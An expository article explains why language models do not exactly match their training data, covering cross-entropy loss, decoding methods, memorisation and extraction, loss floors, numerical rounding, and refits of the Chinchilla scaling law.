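# Why a language model does not exactly match its training data

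## What it would mean for a model to match its training data

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers train a model by running an enormous body of text, the training set, through it and adjusting it to predict that text better. The finished model usually neither fits the text perfectly nor reproduces it on request, and the reasons depend on what counts as a perfect fit.

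### Tokens, context and probabilities

A language model reads and predicts tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. In English most tokens are roughly words, but in other languages they tend to be smaller. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, for example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. The model predicts each token from the tokens before it, called the context, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long in current models.

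For any context, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the context "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The model computes these probabilities from raw scores using a function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Since a power of e is never zero, every token's probability is above 0 and below 1.

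### Scoring a prediction

Training uses a single number, the cross-entropy loss, to measure how badly the model predicted a text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all T tokens of the text.

Loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | tokens 1 to t−1)

With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, and with the logarithm to base 2 it is the bit (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). Here is the sentence "The cat sat down." with made-up probabilities that are easy to work by hand:

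| Token | Probability given to it | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/4 | 2 |
| cat | 1/16 | 4 |
| sat | 1/4 | 2 |
| down | 1/2 | 1 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 |

The total is 10 bits over five tokens, so the loss is 2 bits per token, or 1.39 nats. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 1/1024, the sequence probability: the chance that the model would produce this exact sentence if it drew each token at random from its own probabilities. (The first token has no context. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a special marker at the start of each document, so that "The" has something to follow.)

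To reach a loss of zero, a model would have to assign probability 1 to every token in the training data. Softmax keeps each probability below 1, so a model can only approach this, though it can get close enough that the difference does not matter.

### Training

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

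Each training step computes the loss on a batch of text, works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower that loss, and moves the parameter slightly in that direction. The context is always the true text, even where the model would have guessed something different. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) explains that the loss rewards only the token that really came next, and that the competing tokens lose probability because the total has to stay at 1. If the same context turns up later with a different next token, the later step therefore undoes part of the earlier change, which is one reason a model doesn't exactly match its data.

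One complete pass over the training set is an epoch. Developers track the loss on the training set and the held-out loss, which is the loss on text from the same source that they kept out of training. At first both fall. After enough epochs on a small enough training set, the training loss can keep falling while the held-out loss starts to rise, which is called overfitting. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes overfitting as fitting the training data more closely than the underlying distribution. A closer match to the training data can therefore be a fault, and developers often take steps to prevent overfitting.

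### From probabilities to text

A model's output is a list of probabilities, and turning it into text takes a second procedure. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, an essay for lawyers, are careful to keep the two apart. The second procedure picks a token, adds it to the context and runs the model again. The common ways of picking are these:

- Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. In the example above, "all" would come up 44% of the time and "that" 8%. Over a full vocabulary the many rare tokens add up, so plain sampling now and then picks a very odd one.
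- Temperature is a number by which the procedure divides the raw scores before softmax. At temperature 1 nothing changes. Jurafsky and Martin calculate that "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, while at 10 the four words come out almost equal.
- Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and samples from those. With k = 2 the choice is between "all" at 0.57 and "the" at 0.43.
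- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. It is top-k sampling with k = 1, as *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) notes, and the same context always leads to the same text. Jurafsky and Martin report that this text tends to be generic and repetitive, which is why people seldom use greedy decoding with large models.

None of these methods changes the model's parameters, so the same model can repeat a training passage under one method and depart from it under another. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 50-token passage in which the model assigns every correct token a probability of 90%. This is very good prediction, with a loss of about 0.1 nats per token. Yet sampling produces the exact passage only about once in 200 attempts, since 0.9 to the power of 50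 is roughly 0.5%. For a 100-token passage, the probability falls to 0.0027%. Greedy decoding would produce either passage every time.

### Three things that "matching" can mean

A model could match its training data in any of three senses. It could have zero loss on every training token. It could give each possible continuation of a context the same probability as the source of the text does, where the source is whatever people and habits produced it. Or it could reproduce text from its training data.

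If the training set is large and representative, training most directly pushes a model to match the distribution that its training text came from. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) uses the example "The food was", which could be followed by "delicious", "expensive" or "bland". A model would minimize its expected loss by predicting the true probability of each continuation, though the paper adds that no model can achieve this in practice.

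A tiny corpus shows how far apart the three meanings lie. Suppose a source writes "The food was good" nine times in ten and "The food was cold" the tenth time, and suppose a training set of ten sentences happens to hold exactly nine of the former and one of the latter. A model trained on it sees one context, "The food was", with two different continuations. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) describes real training sets in the same terms, as a list of distinct contexts, each with the proportions in which various tokens follow it. The opening words cost nothing here, because they never vary. All the loss falls on the last word, and it depends on the probability the model gives to "good", with the rest going to "cold":

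| Probability of "good" | Average loss on the last word (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 | 0.362 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.470 |
| 1 | infinite |

The best available value is 0.9, which is also the true one. At that point the model equals its source exactly, and its loss is still well above zero. No further training would help and neither would a bigger model, because "good" and "cold" cannot both have probability 1 after the same three words. (That the true proportions always give the lowest loss is a general theorem.)

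This model also does not reproduce its training set. Ten sampled sentences will have the ten original endings in the original order only about 4% of the time. Greedy decoding always gives "The food was good", so it never produces the tenth sentence. Each sentence the model generates does occur in the training set, but that is because the source has only two possible sentences, and a model trained on a different sample from it would generate the same two. This overlap disappears in longer texts. If a training page has a hundred such sentences, ninety good and ten cold, a model that equals the source will produce them in the same order about once in 130 trillion attempts. The source itself would almost never produce the same page twice either, so a model that often repeated its training pages would be a poor copy of the source.

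### Memorisation and generalisation

The result reverses if each of the ten sentences begins with a different serial number that has nothing to do with the food, and number 7 is the one that ends in "cold". No two contexts are now alike, so a model with enough parameters can learn that "cold" follows number 7 and "good" follows the others. Its loss on the last words can then fall almost to zero, and it will complete sentence 7 correctly when given the opening. But the model no longer matches the source, because in the source the number has no effect on the last word.

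This model is no better at predicting sentence number 11, and it may be worse. If it overfits, carrying its new confidence over to new sentences and giving "good" a probability of 0.99, its expected loss on them is 0.470 nats, compared with 0.325 nats for a probability of 0.9. Real text resembles the numbered sentences more than the unnumbered ones, because a context of several hundred tokens is usually unique. Competition between different continuations of the same context therefore cannot fully explain why large models keep a loss above zero on the text they trained on.

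The numbered example also separates two kinds of learning, generalisation and memorisation. Generalisation is what a model has learned about the source of the text, here the nine-to-one proportion, and it shows in good predictions of new text. Memorisation is any further information the model holds about particular training texts. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation by comparing the number of bits needed to encode a text using a good general model of such text with the number needed when the trained model is available as well. The difference is the amount memorised. Someone who knows only the nine-to-one proportion needs 4.7 bits to encode all ten endings. Someone who also has the fully fitted model needs almost none, so that model has memorised about 4.7 bits. The model that stayed at 0.9 has memorised none.

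Cooper and Grimmelmann define memorisation by copies instead of bits. They say a model has memorised a training text if someone can reconstruct an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model, by any means. This is compatible with the definition based on bits, which also counts much smaller amounts of information, such as a few bits about a passage that nobody can extract from the model.

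Extraction means getting a model to output memorised text, usually by giving it the words that come before. The standard test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and checks whether greedy decoding returns the other 50 exactly. Cooper and colleagues instead calculate the probability that top-k sampling (k = 40, temperature 1) produces those 50 tokens exactly, and count them as extracted if that probability is at least 0.1%. This threshold is strict, because a model reaches it only if the 50 correct tokens have an average probability (geometric mean) of at least about 87%.

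Researchers disagree about how much extraction proves. Morris and colleagues object that people can coax a model into producing almost any string, and that a model that can do arithmetic will output the right sum without having stored it. In their experiments on text free of duplicates, the share of training passages they could extract shrank as the training set grew, until it nearly matched the share for passages the model had never seen, and by then the successes were generalisation. Cooper and colleagues hold that when a model produces a long, distinctive passage with high probability, storage is the only plausible explanation. Both seem right about their own cases, because extraction is weak evidence of storage for a stock phrase or a list of numbers in order but strong evidence for a page of a novel.

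### The question

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with publicly available parameters on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part, though one model had memorised a few books almost entirely. The study found that neither side's description of language models in the lawsuits over copyrighted training data holds in general. Authors have described the models as giant copying machines, and technology companies have answered that they contain only statistical correlations.

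Whether a model can match its training data exactly depends partly on how much data there is relative to the model's size. Morris and colleagues cite a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. When they trained models on small sets of random data, every model with enough capacity memorised the whole set. A model trained on a large dataset does not match all of it exactly, but sometimes matches particular texts within it. The same training procedure produces both results.

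## The lowest loss a training set allows, in theory

The lowest loss a model can reach is different for new text and for its training text. On new text, the limit is the uncertainty of the source, because when a writer could have continued in several ways, no model can be sure which one the writer chose. On the training text, the limit depends on which contexts repeat within that text, and it is usually far lower. Both limits follow from the definition of cross-entropy loss.

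### The floor on new text

Take a single context. Let p(y) be the true probability that token y comes next, and q(y) the probability the model gives it. The expected loss is −Σ p(y) ln q(y), summed over the whole vocabulary. Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) ln p(y) splits it into two parts:

Expected loss = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)]

The part without q is the entropy of the next token. It does not depend on the model, so training cannot change it. The part with q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Gibbs' inequality states that this divergence is never negative. To prove it, note that ln x is at most x − 1 for any positive x. So Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1), which equals Σ q − Σ p and cannot exceed zero. The divergence is −Σ p ln(q/p), so it is at least zero, and it equals zero only if q equals p for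 every token.

Averaging over all contexts gives the general identity:

Expected loss = conditional entropy + expected divergence

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) calls the entropy the irreducible loss and the divergence the reducible loss. In the earlier "The food was" example, the entropy contributes 0.325 nats to every model's loss. The divergence adds 0.037 nats if the model gives "good" a probability of 0.8, 0.144 nats if it gives 0.99, and nothing if it gives the true value of 0.9.

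The irreducible loss is zero only if the context always determines the next token. Badger and Neligeorge (2025) point out in *Know Your Limits* that this cannot be true of language, because people have some choice in how they complete almost any text.

The irreducible loss depends on the information in the model's context. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes the loss at each context length as approaching the conditional entropy for that length from above, which falls as the context grows. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, separates uncertainty that more information could remove from uncertainty that it could not. A model asked about a company's software may be uncertain only because its context lacks the code, while some uncertainty about a poem remains whatever information is added. Majumdar also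 notes that many token sequences can satisfy the same programming task, since names and formatting vary. A model could therefore pass every test of its code and still have a positive loss on the tokens of any particular solution.

### The floor on one training set

Take a training set as before, as a list of distinct contexts, each with the frequencies of the tokens that follow it. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* shows that the same algebra then applies, with these observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities:

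Training loss = entropy of the observed frequencies + divergence of the model from them

The entropy term, weighted by how often each context occurs, is the training-set floor. Suppose one token follows a context nine times and another token follows it once. The lowest possible average loss at those ten positions is

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 nats

or 3.25 nats in total. A context that always has the same continuation adds nothing, because probability 1 would be right every time. So if these ten positions belong to a training set of 1,000 tokens in which every other context has a single continuation, the floor for the whole set is only 0.00325 nats per token.

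The 0.325 nats equals the irreducible loss of the food source only because this sample's proportions exactly match the source's. About 35% of ten-sentence samples from that source would contain no "cold", and their floor would be zero. Over all samples of ten, the floor averages about 0.27 nats. It can never average more than the irreducible loss, because the floor is the lowest loss any predictor can achieve on the sample, including one that uses the true probabilities.

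### A million memorised documents

Suppose a training set consists of a million different documents, each 1,000 tokens long and appearing once. Even a model that has memorised all of them has a loss above zero, because at the start of a document the context contains only a start marker, and all million documents are equally likely to follow. The model minimises its average loss by giving each document a sequence probability of one in a million. (The probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so favouring some documents takes probability from others and raises the average loss.) The loss is therefore ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats per document, or 0.0138 nats per token.

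All of this loss comes from the opening tokens. If each token ruled out nine-tenths of the remaining documents, the first six tokens would each have a loss of ln 10 = 2.3 nats, after which only one document would remain. The other 994 tokens would have zero loss. The minimum loss grows very slowly with the number of documents. With a billion documents instead of a million, it is 20.7 nats per document instead of 13.8.

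For comparison, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo use an estimate of about 0.32 nats per byte for the irreducible loss of recent web text. At four bytes per token, that is about 1.3 nats per token, roughly ninety times the floor in this example.

### Long contexts seldom repeat

The example assumes that documents soon diverge, and real documents do so within a few tokens. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built an index of 5 trillion tokens that supports lookups of strings of any length. They estimated that it contains at least 2 quadrillion different strings. For each token in a set of held-out documents, they also found the longest run of tokens immediately before it that occurs anywhere in a corpus of 360 billion tokens. The median run was only six tokens long.

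In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) searched the Pile, a public training corpus of 334 billion tokens, for strings from text that people wrote after its cutoff date. They found that 98% of the 10-token strings and 100% of the 100-token strings, rounded to the nearest percent, were absent.

Merrill and colleagues calculate that almost all strings of 23 tokens or more should be new. They assume that nine tokens in ten carry at least 1.8 bits of uncertainty, which they admit may be a strong assumption. By a rough count, a string of 24 tokens then carries about 39 bits. This is equivalent to a choice among some 500 billion equally likely strings, which is more than the number of tokens in the Pile. Ten more tokens multiply the number of equally likely strings by about 75,000.

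Duplicated text is the large exception. In the Pile's own validation set, a quarter of the documents share a 50-token string with the training set, and 2.4% of them appear in it whole (the test used the first 1,000 tokens of each). Duplicates raise the lowest possible loss only where the same text has different continuations, for example at the end of a licence notice that opens thousands of different program files. Two complete copies of a document don't raise it, because each context still has a single continuation. Merrill and colleagues found a 64-token piece of such a notice that occurs 45,000 times in the Pile.

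*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* calls a training set in which every context has one continuation "essentially improbable" in practice. That is right for a corpus as a whole, since openings and standard phrases repeat. But nearly all positions can still have one continuation, as 994 of every 1,000 do in the example above. Repeats are much more common in the short texts that theorists like to experiment on. In *Next-token prediction capacity*, Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024) cut 1,000 children's stories to ten tokens each, which left only 2,637 distinct contexts.

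### Reaching the training-set floor means memorising

If most contexts in a corpus occur only once, the lowest loss the corpus allows is far below the irreducible loss, and a model can reach it only by storing information about that specific text.

Suppose a predictor is fixed before the source produces a text. Let p be the text's true probability and q the probability the predictor gives it. The average of q/p over everything the source might produce is Σ p × (q/p) = Σ q, which is at most 1. Since q/p is never negative, the probability that it reaches 2^k is at most 1 in 2^k. The chance that this predictor beats the true probabilities by 100 bits is therefore less than one in 10^30. A model that beats them by much more must have parameters that depend on the text.

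In the million-document example, with an irreducible loss of 1.3 nats per token, a typical document would have a total loss of about 1,270 nats under the true probabilities but has a total loss of 13.8 nats under the memorising model. The difference is about 1,800 bits per document, or 1.8 billion bits for the set. By the measure of Morris and colleagues, the model has memorised 1.8 billion bits, and it needs enough capacity to store them.

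This certainty about the training text leads to high loss on new text. In the held-out documents that Liu and colleagues examined, more than half of all tokens followed a run of text that has only one continuation in the corpus. The actual next token matched that continuation 75% of the time. A model that gave that continuation probability 1 would have infinite loss on the other quarter.

Badger and Neligeorge turn this into a training rule. They prove that a model trained toward the entropy of its data generalises better, in a certain sense, than one trained to a loss below that. They also used a separate model to estimate the entropy of individual tokens. Language models trained to approach these estimates without going below them did better on new text than models trained as usual. The models were fairly small (75 to 250 million parameters), and the method depends on how accurate the entropy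 estimates are.

Lowering the training loss past this point can still help if the aim is correct answers rather than good probabilities. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) argue in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that further training can improve a simple classifier's predictions on new examples even while its held-out loss rises.

### Why training stops short even of that floor

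Because softmax keeps every probability below 1, some loss always remains, though it can be very small. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the correct one leads each of the others by the same amount in raw score. The loss is then ln(1 + 99,999 × e^(−lead)):

| Lead in raw score | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.71 |
| 15 | 0.030 |
| 20 | 0.0002 |
| 30 | 0.00000001 |

When a context has only one continuation, the loss reaches zero only if that token's score leads the others by an infinite amount. A context with several continuations also requires infinite gaps to reach its lowest possible loss, or floor. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* distinguishes two requirements on the scores. The gap between "good" and "cold" should be ln 9, or about 2.2, which is finite. But every token that never follows the context should get probability zero, so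 its score has to fall infinitely far behind. Every finite set of parameters therefore leaves the loss above the floor. For linear models with enough parameters, the paper proves that gradient descent (the step-by-step procedure described earlier) approaches the floor as the parameters grow without bound.

This explains little of the loss in real models, because a lead of 20 already makes the gap negligible and small experiments get very close to the floor. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on a tiny set of simplified children's stories. The set had a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 3,050 contexts, about 400 of them distinct. The loss came within about 0.0001 of the floor.

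Madden and colleagues prove that the number of parameters needed to match arbitrary next-token frequencies grows in proportion to the number of distinct contexts times the vocabulary size, and that a one-layer transformer of about that size is enough. In their experiment on the shortened stories, they trained models without weight decay for 50,000 steps, each on the full dataset, and the larger models came within 1% of the lowest possible loss. The number of parameters needed to get that close rose roughly in line with the number of contexts.

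#### Shrinking gradients

Training also slows down as the fit improves. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's score has size 1 − q, where q is that token's probability. This size is 0.5 at q = 0.5 and 0.01 at q = 0.99. When q is close to 1, it nearly equals the loss, so lowering the loss also shrinks the gradient that would lower it further.

Soudry and colleagues analyzed the training of linear models on separable data, meaning data for which some setting of the parameters gets every example right. The loss tends to zero, but no finite parameters make it exactly zero. The parameters grow like the logarithm of the number of steps, and the loss falls in proportion to one over the number of steps. At that rate, a loss of 0.01 after 1,000 steps would fall to 0.001 after about 10,000 steps and to 0.0001 after about 100,000.

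This result applies to plain gradient descent, but most developers train language models with Adam or a variant of it. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, which cancels much of the slowdown. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) explains that the steps stay near full size until the gradients become as small as epsilon, a constant in Adam's formula that defaults to 0.00000001. So shrinking gradients alone cannot explain a large remaining loss under Adam.

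#### Deliberate limits

Developers also deliberately limit how closely a model can fit its training data. Weight decay pulls the parameters toward zero, while a perfect fit would need them to grow forever, so the best values are finite. In a toy model whose only parameter is the correct token's lead m over all the others combined, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Adding a penalty of 0.005 × m² makes the best lead about 3.4, where the loss before the penalty is 0.034.

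With Adam, the balance can be much closer to a perfect fit. Barron and colleagues trained small transformers on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) with strong weight decay. The lead levelled off near ln(1/epsilon), or 18.4, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.00000001. Without weight decay, the lead kept rising. Each training step used the whole training set. In a language model, a given document supplies a gradient only at the steps that include it, while weight decay acts at every step, so decay probably erases more of the details of individual documents.

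Label smoothing changes the training target. The developer trains the model to give the correct token a probability of, say, 0.9 and to spread the remaining 0.1 over the vocabulary. A model that meets this target exactly has a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats on the correct tokens, even where the training-set floor is zero. Early stopping ends training when the held-out loss starts to rise. In a large enough model, this happens well before the training loss reaches its floor.

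#### Rounding

Computers store numbers with limited precision, which can stop learning when a model fits its training data almost perfectly. To compute the loss, standard software adds 1 (for the correct token) to a small number (for all the other tokens combined). If the small number is too small, rounding removes it. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) call this Softmax Collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. The computed loss and the gradient for the correct token are then exactly zero, although the true loss is still positive.

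The point at which this happens depends on the number format. Barron and colleagues put it at a lead over the other tokens combined of about 5.5 in bfloat16 (a 16-bit format common in AI), 16.6 in 32-bit numbers and 36.7 in 64-bit numbers. The true loss at those points is about 0.004, 0.00000006 and 0.0000000000000001 nats. A reported loss of zero in bfloat16 can therefore hide a true loss of up to 0.004. (*Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) distinguishes this failure, absorption, from underflow, where a number becomes too small for the computer to represent at all.)

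Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic problems without weight decay. Once the networks got every training example right, further training lowered the loss mainly by scaling up all the scores, which changed no predictions but led to the collapse. The collapse came earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic, and earlier on smaller datasets. When they replaced softmax with a function that avoids the rounding, networks that had only memorised went on to generalise.

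Rounding can also undo a good fit. It can make the gradient for the correct token vanish while the gradients for the other tokens remain. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) traces sudden jumps in the loss late in training to this imbalance. In one run by Barron and colleagues, such a jump cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%. With a corrected formula, the same network reached 85%.

### From the proofs to real training runs

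The two identities hold for any model and any text, but the floor that applies to a training curve depends on whether the model has already trained on the text being measured. Developers usually record the loss on each batch just before the model learns from it. If a run goes through its text only once and the text has no duplicates, every recorded loss is a loss on new text, so its expected value cannot fall below the irreducible loss, however large the model is. The training-set floor matters when a run makes several passes, or when someone tests the finished model on its training text.

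The results about training itself carry over less well. Soudry and colleagues' rate is for linear models. Madden and colleagues proved that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them, and their experiment covers only short texts and small models. The rounding studies used arithmetic problems and images of digits, where a model can get every training example right. A language model whose average loss is above 1 nat per token is far above the level at which 32-bit rounding matters, although its loss on some of the easiest tokens may fall that low.

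None of these proofs gives the size of the irreducible loss for real text, because nobody knows the true probabilities. A model's own uncertainty does not reveal it either. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that a fully calibrated model's average loss equals the average entropy of its predictions, regardless of how much of that loss a better model could remove. In their example, a model that ignores the context and gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency is perfectly calibrated but predicts very badly.

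Researchers therefore estimate the irreducible loss by training many models and extrapolating, and the estimate can depend on the formula they choose. *Scaling Laws for Code* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) fitted two formulas to the same 117 training runs on computer code. Both matched the measured losses to within about 1% on average, but one implied a limit of about 0.22 nats per token and the other a limit of zero. A limit of zero is hard to believe because programmers choose names and comments so freely, but the fit alone could not rule it out.

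## How much loss remains in practice

Most large training runs go through their text only once, so the training loss that developers report is measured on text new to the model and behaves like held-out loss. A final training loss of 2 nats per token therefore does not mean that the model failed to fit text it had already trained on.

Luo and colleagues trained 117 code models on text from a corpus of about 896 billion tokens. The longest run used 128 billion tokens, a seventh of the corpus, but they still measured the loss on separate text, a private codebase of 6.3 million tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) used the training loss as their estimate of the loss on new text, because none of their runs reached the end of their training corpus.

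The two losses can still differ a little. Duplicated passages lower the training loss because the model has already trained on the first copy when it reaches the second. Smoothing the curve raises the training loss because the average includes losses from slightly earlier, worse versions of the model. When developers repeat the data on purpose, the gap can become large.

### From a guessing game to current models

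Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English in 1951 with a guessing game. A person reads a stretch of text and guesses the next letter until they get it right, and the experimenter records the number of guesses. Someone who would make exactly the same guesses could rebuild the text from these numbers alone, so the numbers contain as much information as the text. Their entropy therefore gives an upper bound on the entropy of English, and a related formula gives a lower bound. With 100 letters of context and an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, Shannon's bounds were about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

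A language model can play this game without repeated guesses, because it gives every token a probability. Its average loss is an upper bound on the conditional entropy. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) tested four models on web text and found that the models' losses at 100 characters of context fall within Shannon's bounds.

With more context the losses are lower. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured many public models on 96 web documents that carry dates from June to August 2026, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on them. They give losses per byte, which is one character in plain English text, because different models cut the same text into different tokens:

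| Model | Nats per byte | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 0.915 | 1.32 |
| Pythia, 405 million | 0.588 | 0.85 |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion | 0.446 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.395 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671 billion | 0.366 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.334 | 0.48 |

The last three values are below Shannon's lower bound. They don't contradict it, because the models had up to 1,024 tokens of context (nearly 5,000 characters), while Shannon's players had 100 letters and a smaller alphabet.

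Pythia's tokens average 4.7 bytes on these documents. At that length, the best loss in the table is about 1.57 nats per token, so the correct token gets a probability of about 21% (geometric mean). This is far from a perfect fit, but we can't tell from this number alone how much of the loss a better model could remove.

### The scaling law, term by term

To separate the removable part from the rest, researchers usually fit the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues to the losses of many models that differ in size and in amount of training text:

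L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five quantities are fitted constants.

- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. With α = 0.34, doubling the number of parameters cuts this term by 21%.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training text, and it shrinks in the same way as D grows.
- E is what remains when both N and D are unlimited. If the formula is right, E is the irreducible loss.

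Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. From the results they estimated E, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, at 1.69 nats per token. They also trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on about 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size trained on that much data, the fitted law predicts a loss of 1.92, made up of 1.69 for E, 0.09 for limited size and 0.14 for limited data. According to this fit, 88% of Chinchilla's predicted loss would remain however much the model and its data were scaled up.

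### Refitting the same runs

The research organisation Epoch AI later checked the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). Hoffmann and colleagues had published their runs only as coloured points in a figure, so Epoch AI recovered 240 usable runs from their positions and colours, with each loss accurate to about 0.01. Fitting the same formula to these runs gave E = 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03.

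The difference came mainly from a bug in the original fitting program, which averaged the errors over the runs when it should have summed them. This made the numbers so small that the optimiser stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. The paper also rounds β to 0.28, while comments in its source file give 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, this rounding inflates the data term by about 13%.

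The two fits hardly differ for small models. These are the losses they predict, with the unrounded constants:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Original fit | Epoch AI fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.531 | 2.530 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| 405 billion | 15 trillion | 1.813 | 1.893 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.693 | 1.817 |

At 1 billion parameters, no experiment could distinguish the fits. At the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the original fit predicts a loss of 1.813, which is below the lowest possible loss under the Epoch AI fit, 1.817.

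More recent refits moved E again. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, fitted the formula to 217 of the recovered runs and varied how the fit penalises errors. With squared errors in the loss, E came out at 1.905. Squared errors in the logarithm of the loss gave 1.893. A penalty called the Huber loss, under which outlying runs count for less, gave 1.827. So the choice of penalty alone moves E by 0.08 nats, more than twice the standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues found. (A standard error covers the luck of which runs happened to be in the data, for one fixed method.)

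Across all these fits, E ranges from 1.69 to 1.91 nats per token, which is as much uncertainty as a uniform choice among 5.4 to 6.7 tokens. Czech and colleagues recovered all five constants almost exactly from noiseless synthetic data, so the fitting algorithms themselves do not cause the spread. Losses from real runs are noisy, and the formula may be only roughly right for them.

None of these values carries over directly to another model or text. A tokenizer with longer tokens raises the loss per token even if the text is equally predictable, and a corpus with more code or boilerplate lowers it.

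### Fits that agree on the data and disagree beyond it

E is hard to estimate because a curve that will level off soon and a curve that will keep falling slowly can look the same over the range where anyone has trained models. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show how severe this problem can be in *Ambiguous Fits*. They simulated ten training runs, with 2% noise, from a curve that falls quickly at first and more slowly later but has no floor. They then fitted E + A/C^α to the results, where C is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

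Two of the fits matched the points almost equally well, with fitting errors less than 0.12% apart. Their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75 when extrapolated to 300 times the largest budget. Mlodozeniec and Frei also calculated the range of predictions from every fit within 1% of the best, which was 0.120 to 0.239 at that extrapolated budget.

Their formula for the true curve gives a loss of about 0.045 at the same budget, which is outside that range. The bend in the curve resembles the start of a plateau, so a good fit to the ten points requires a positive E, although the true limit is zero. The example shows how a fit can go wrong, but they designed it to be ambiguous, so it is not evidence of how often this happens.

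They found a similar problem in four real sets of runs, including those behind Chinchilla and Llama 3. For each set, they took the standard procedure's fit and searched for others that matched the runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest training budget, the fits' estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this spread comes from poor optimisation, because the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But the search could have missed more extreme fits, so the true spread may be wider.

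Ravanbakhsh and colleagues deal with this by reporting a range. They used 28 groups of models from five families and assumed that all five share the same floor on the recent web documents. For each candidate floor, they refitted the other constants and kept the floor if its fitting error was at most about 26% above the lowest. The best-fitting floor was 0.317 nats per byte, and the range was 0.260 to 0.352. They then cut the top of the range to 0.334 because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already reached that loss. They describe the result as a sensitivity range, not a confidence interval.

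How close the best model is to the floor depends heavily on where in this range the floor lies. If it is at the top, no model can improve on DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss. If it is 0.317, a better model could lower that loss by about 5%, and if it is 0.260, by 22%.

### Longer contexts lower the floor

The irreducible loss falls as the context grows. A scaling-law experiment usually keeps the context length fixed, so its E estimates the irreducible loss for that length only.

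Shannon thought the entropy of English levels off at around 100 letters of context. Hilberg later argued that Shannon's data fit a curve that falls as one over the square root of the context length. On that curve, the entropy would fall tenfold between 100 and 10,000 letters and keep falling toward zero.

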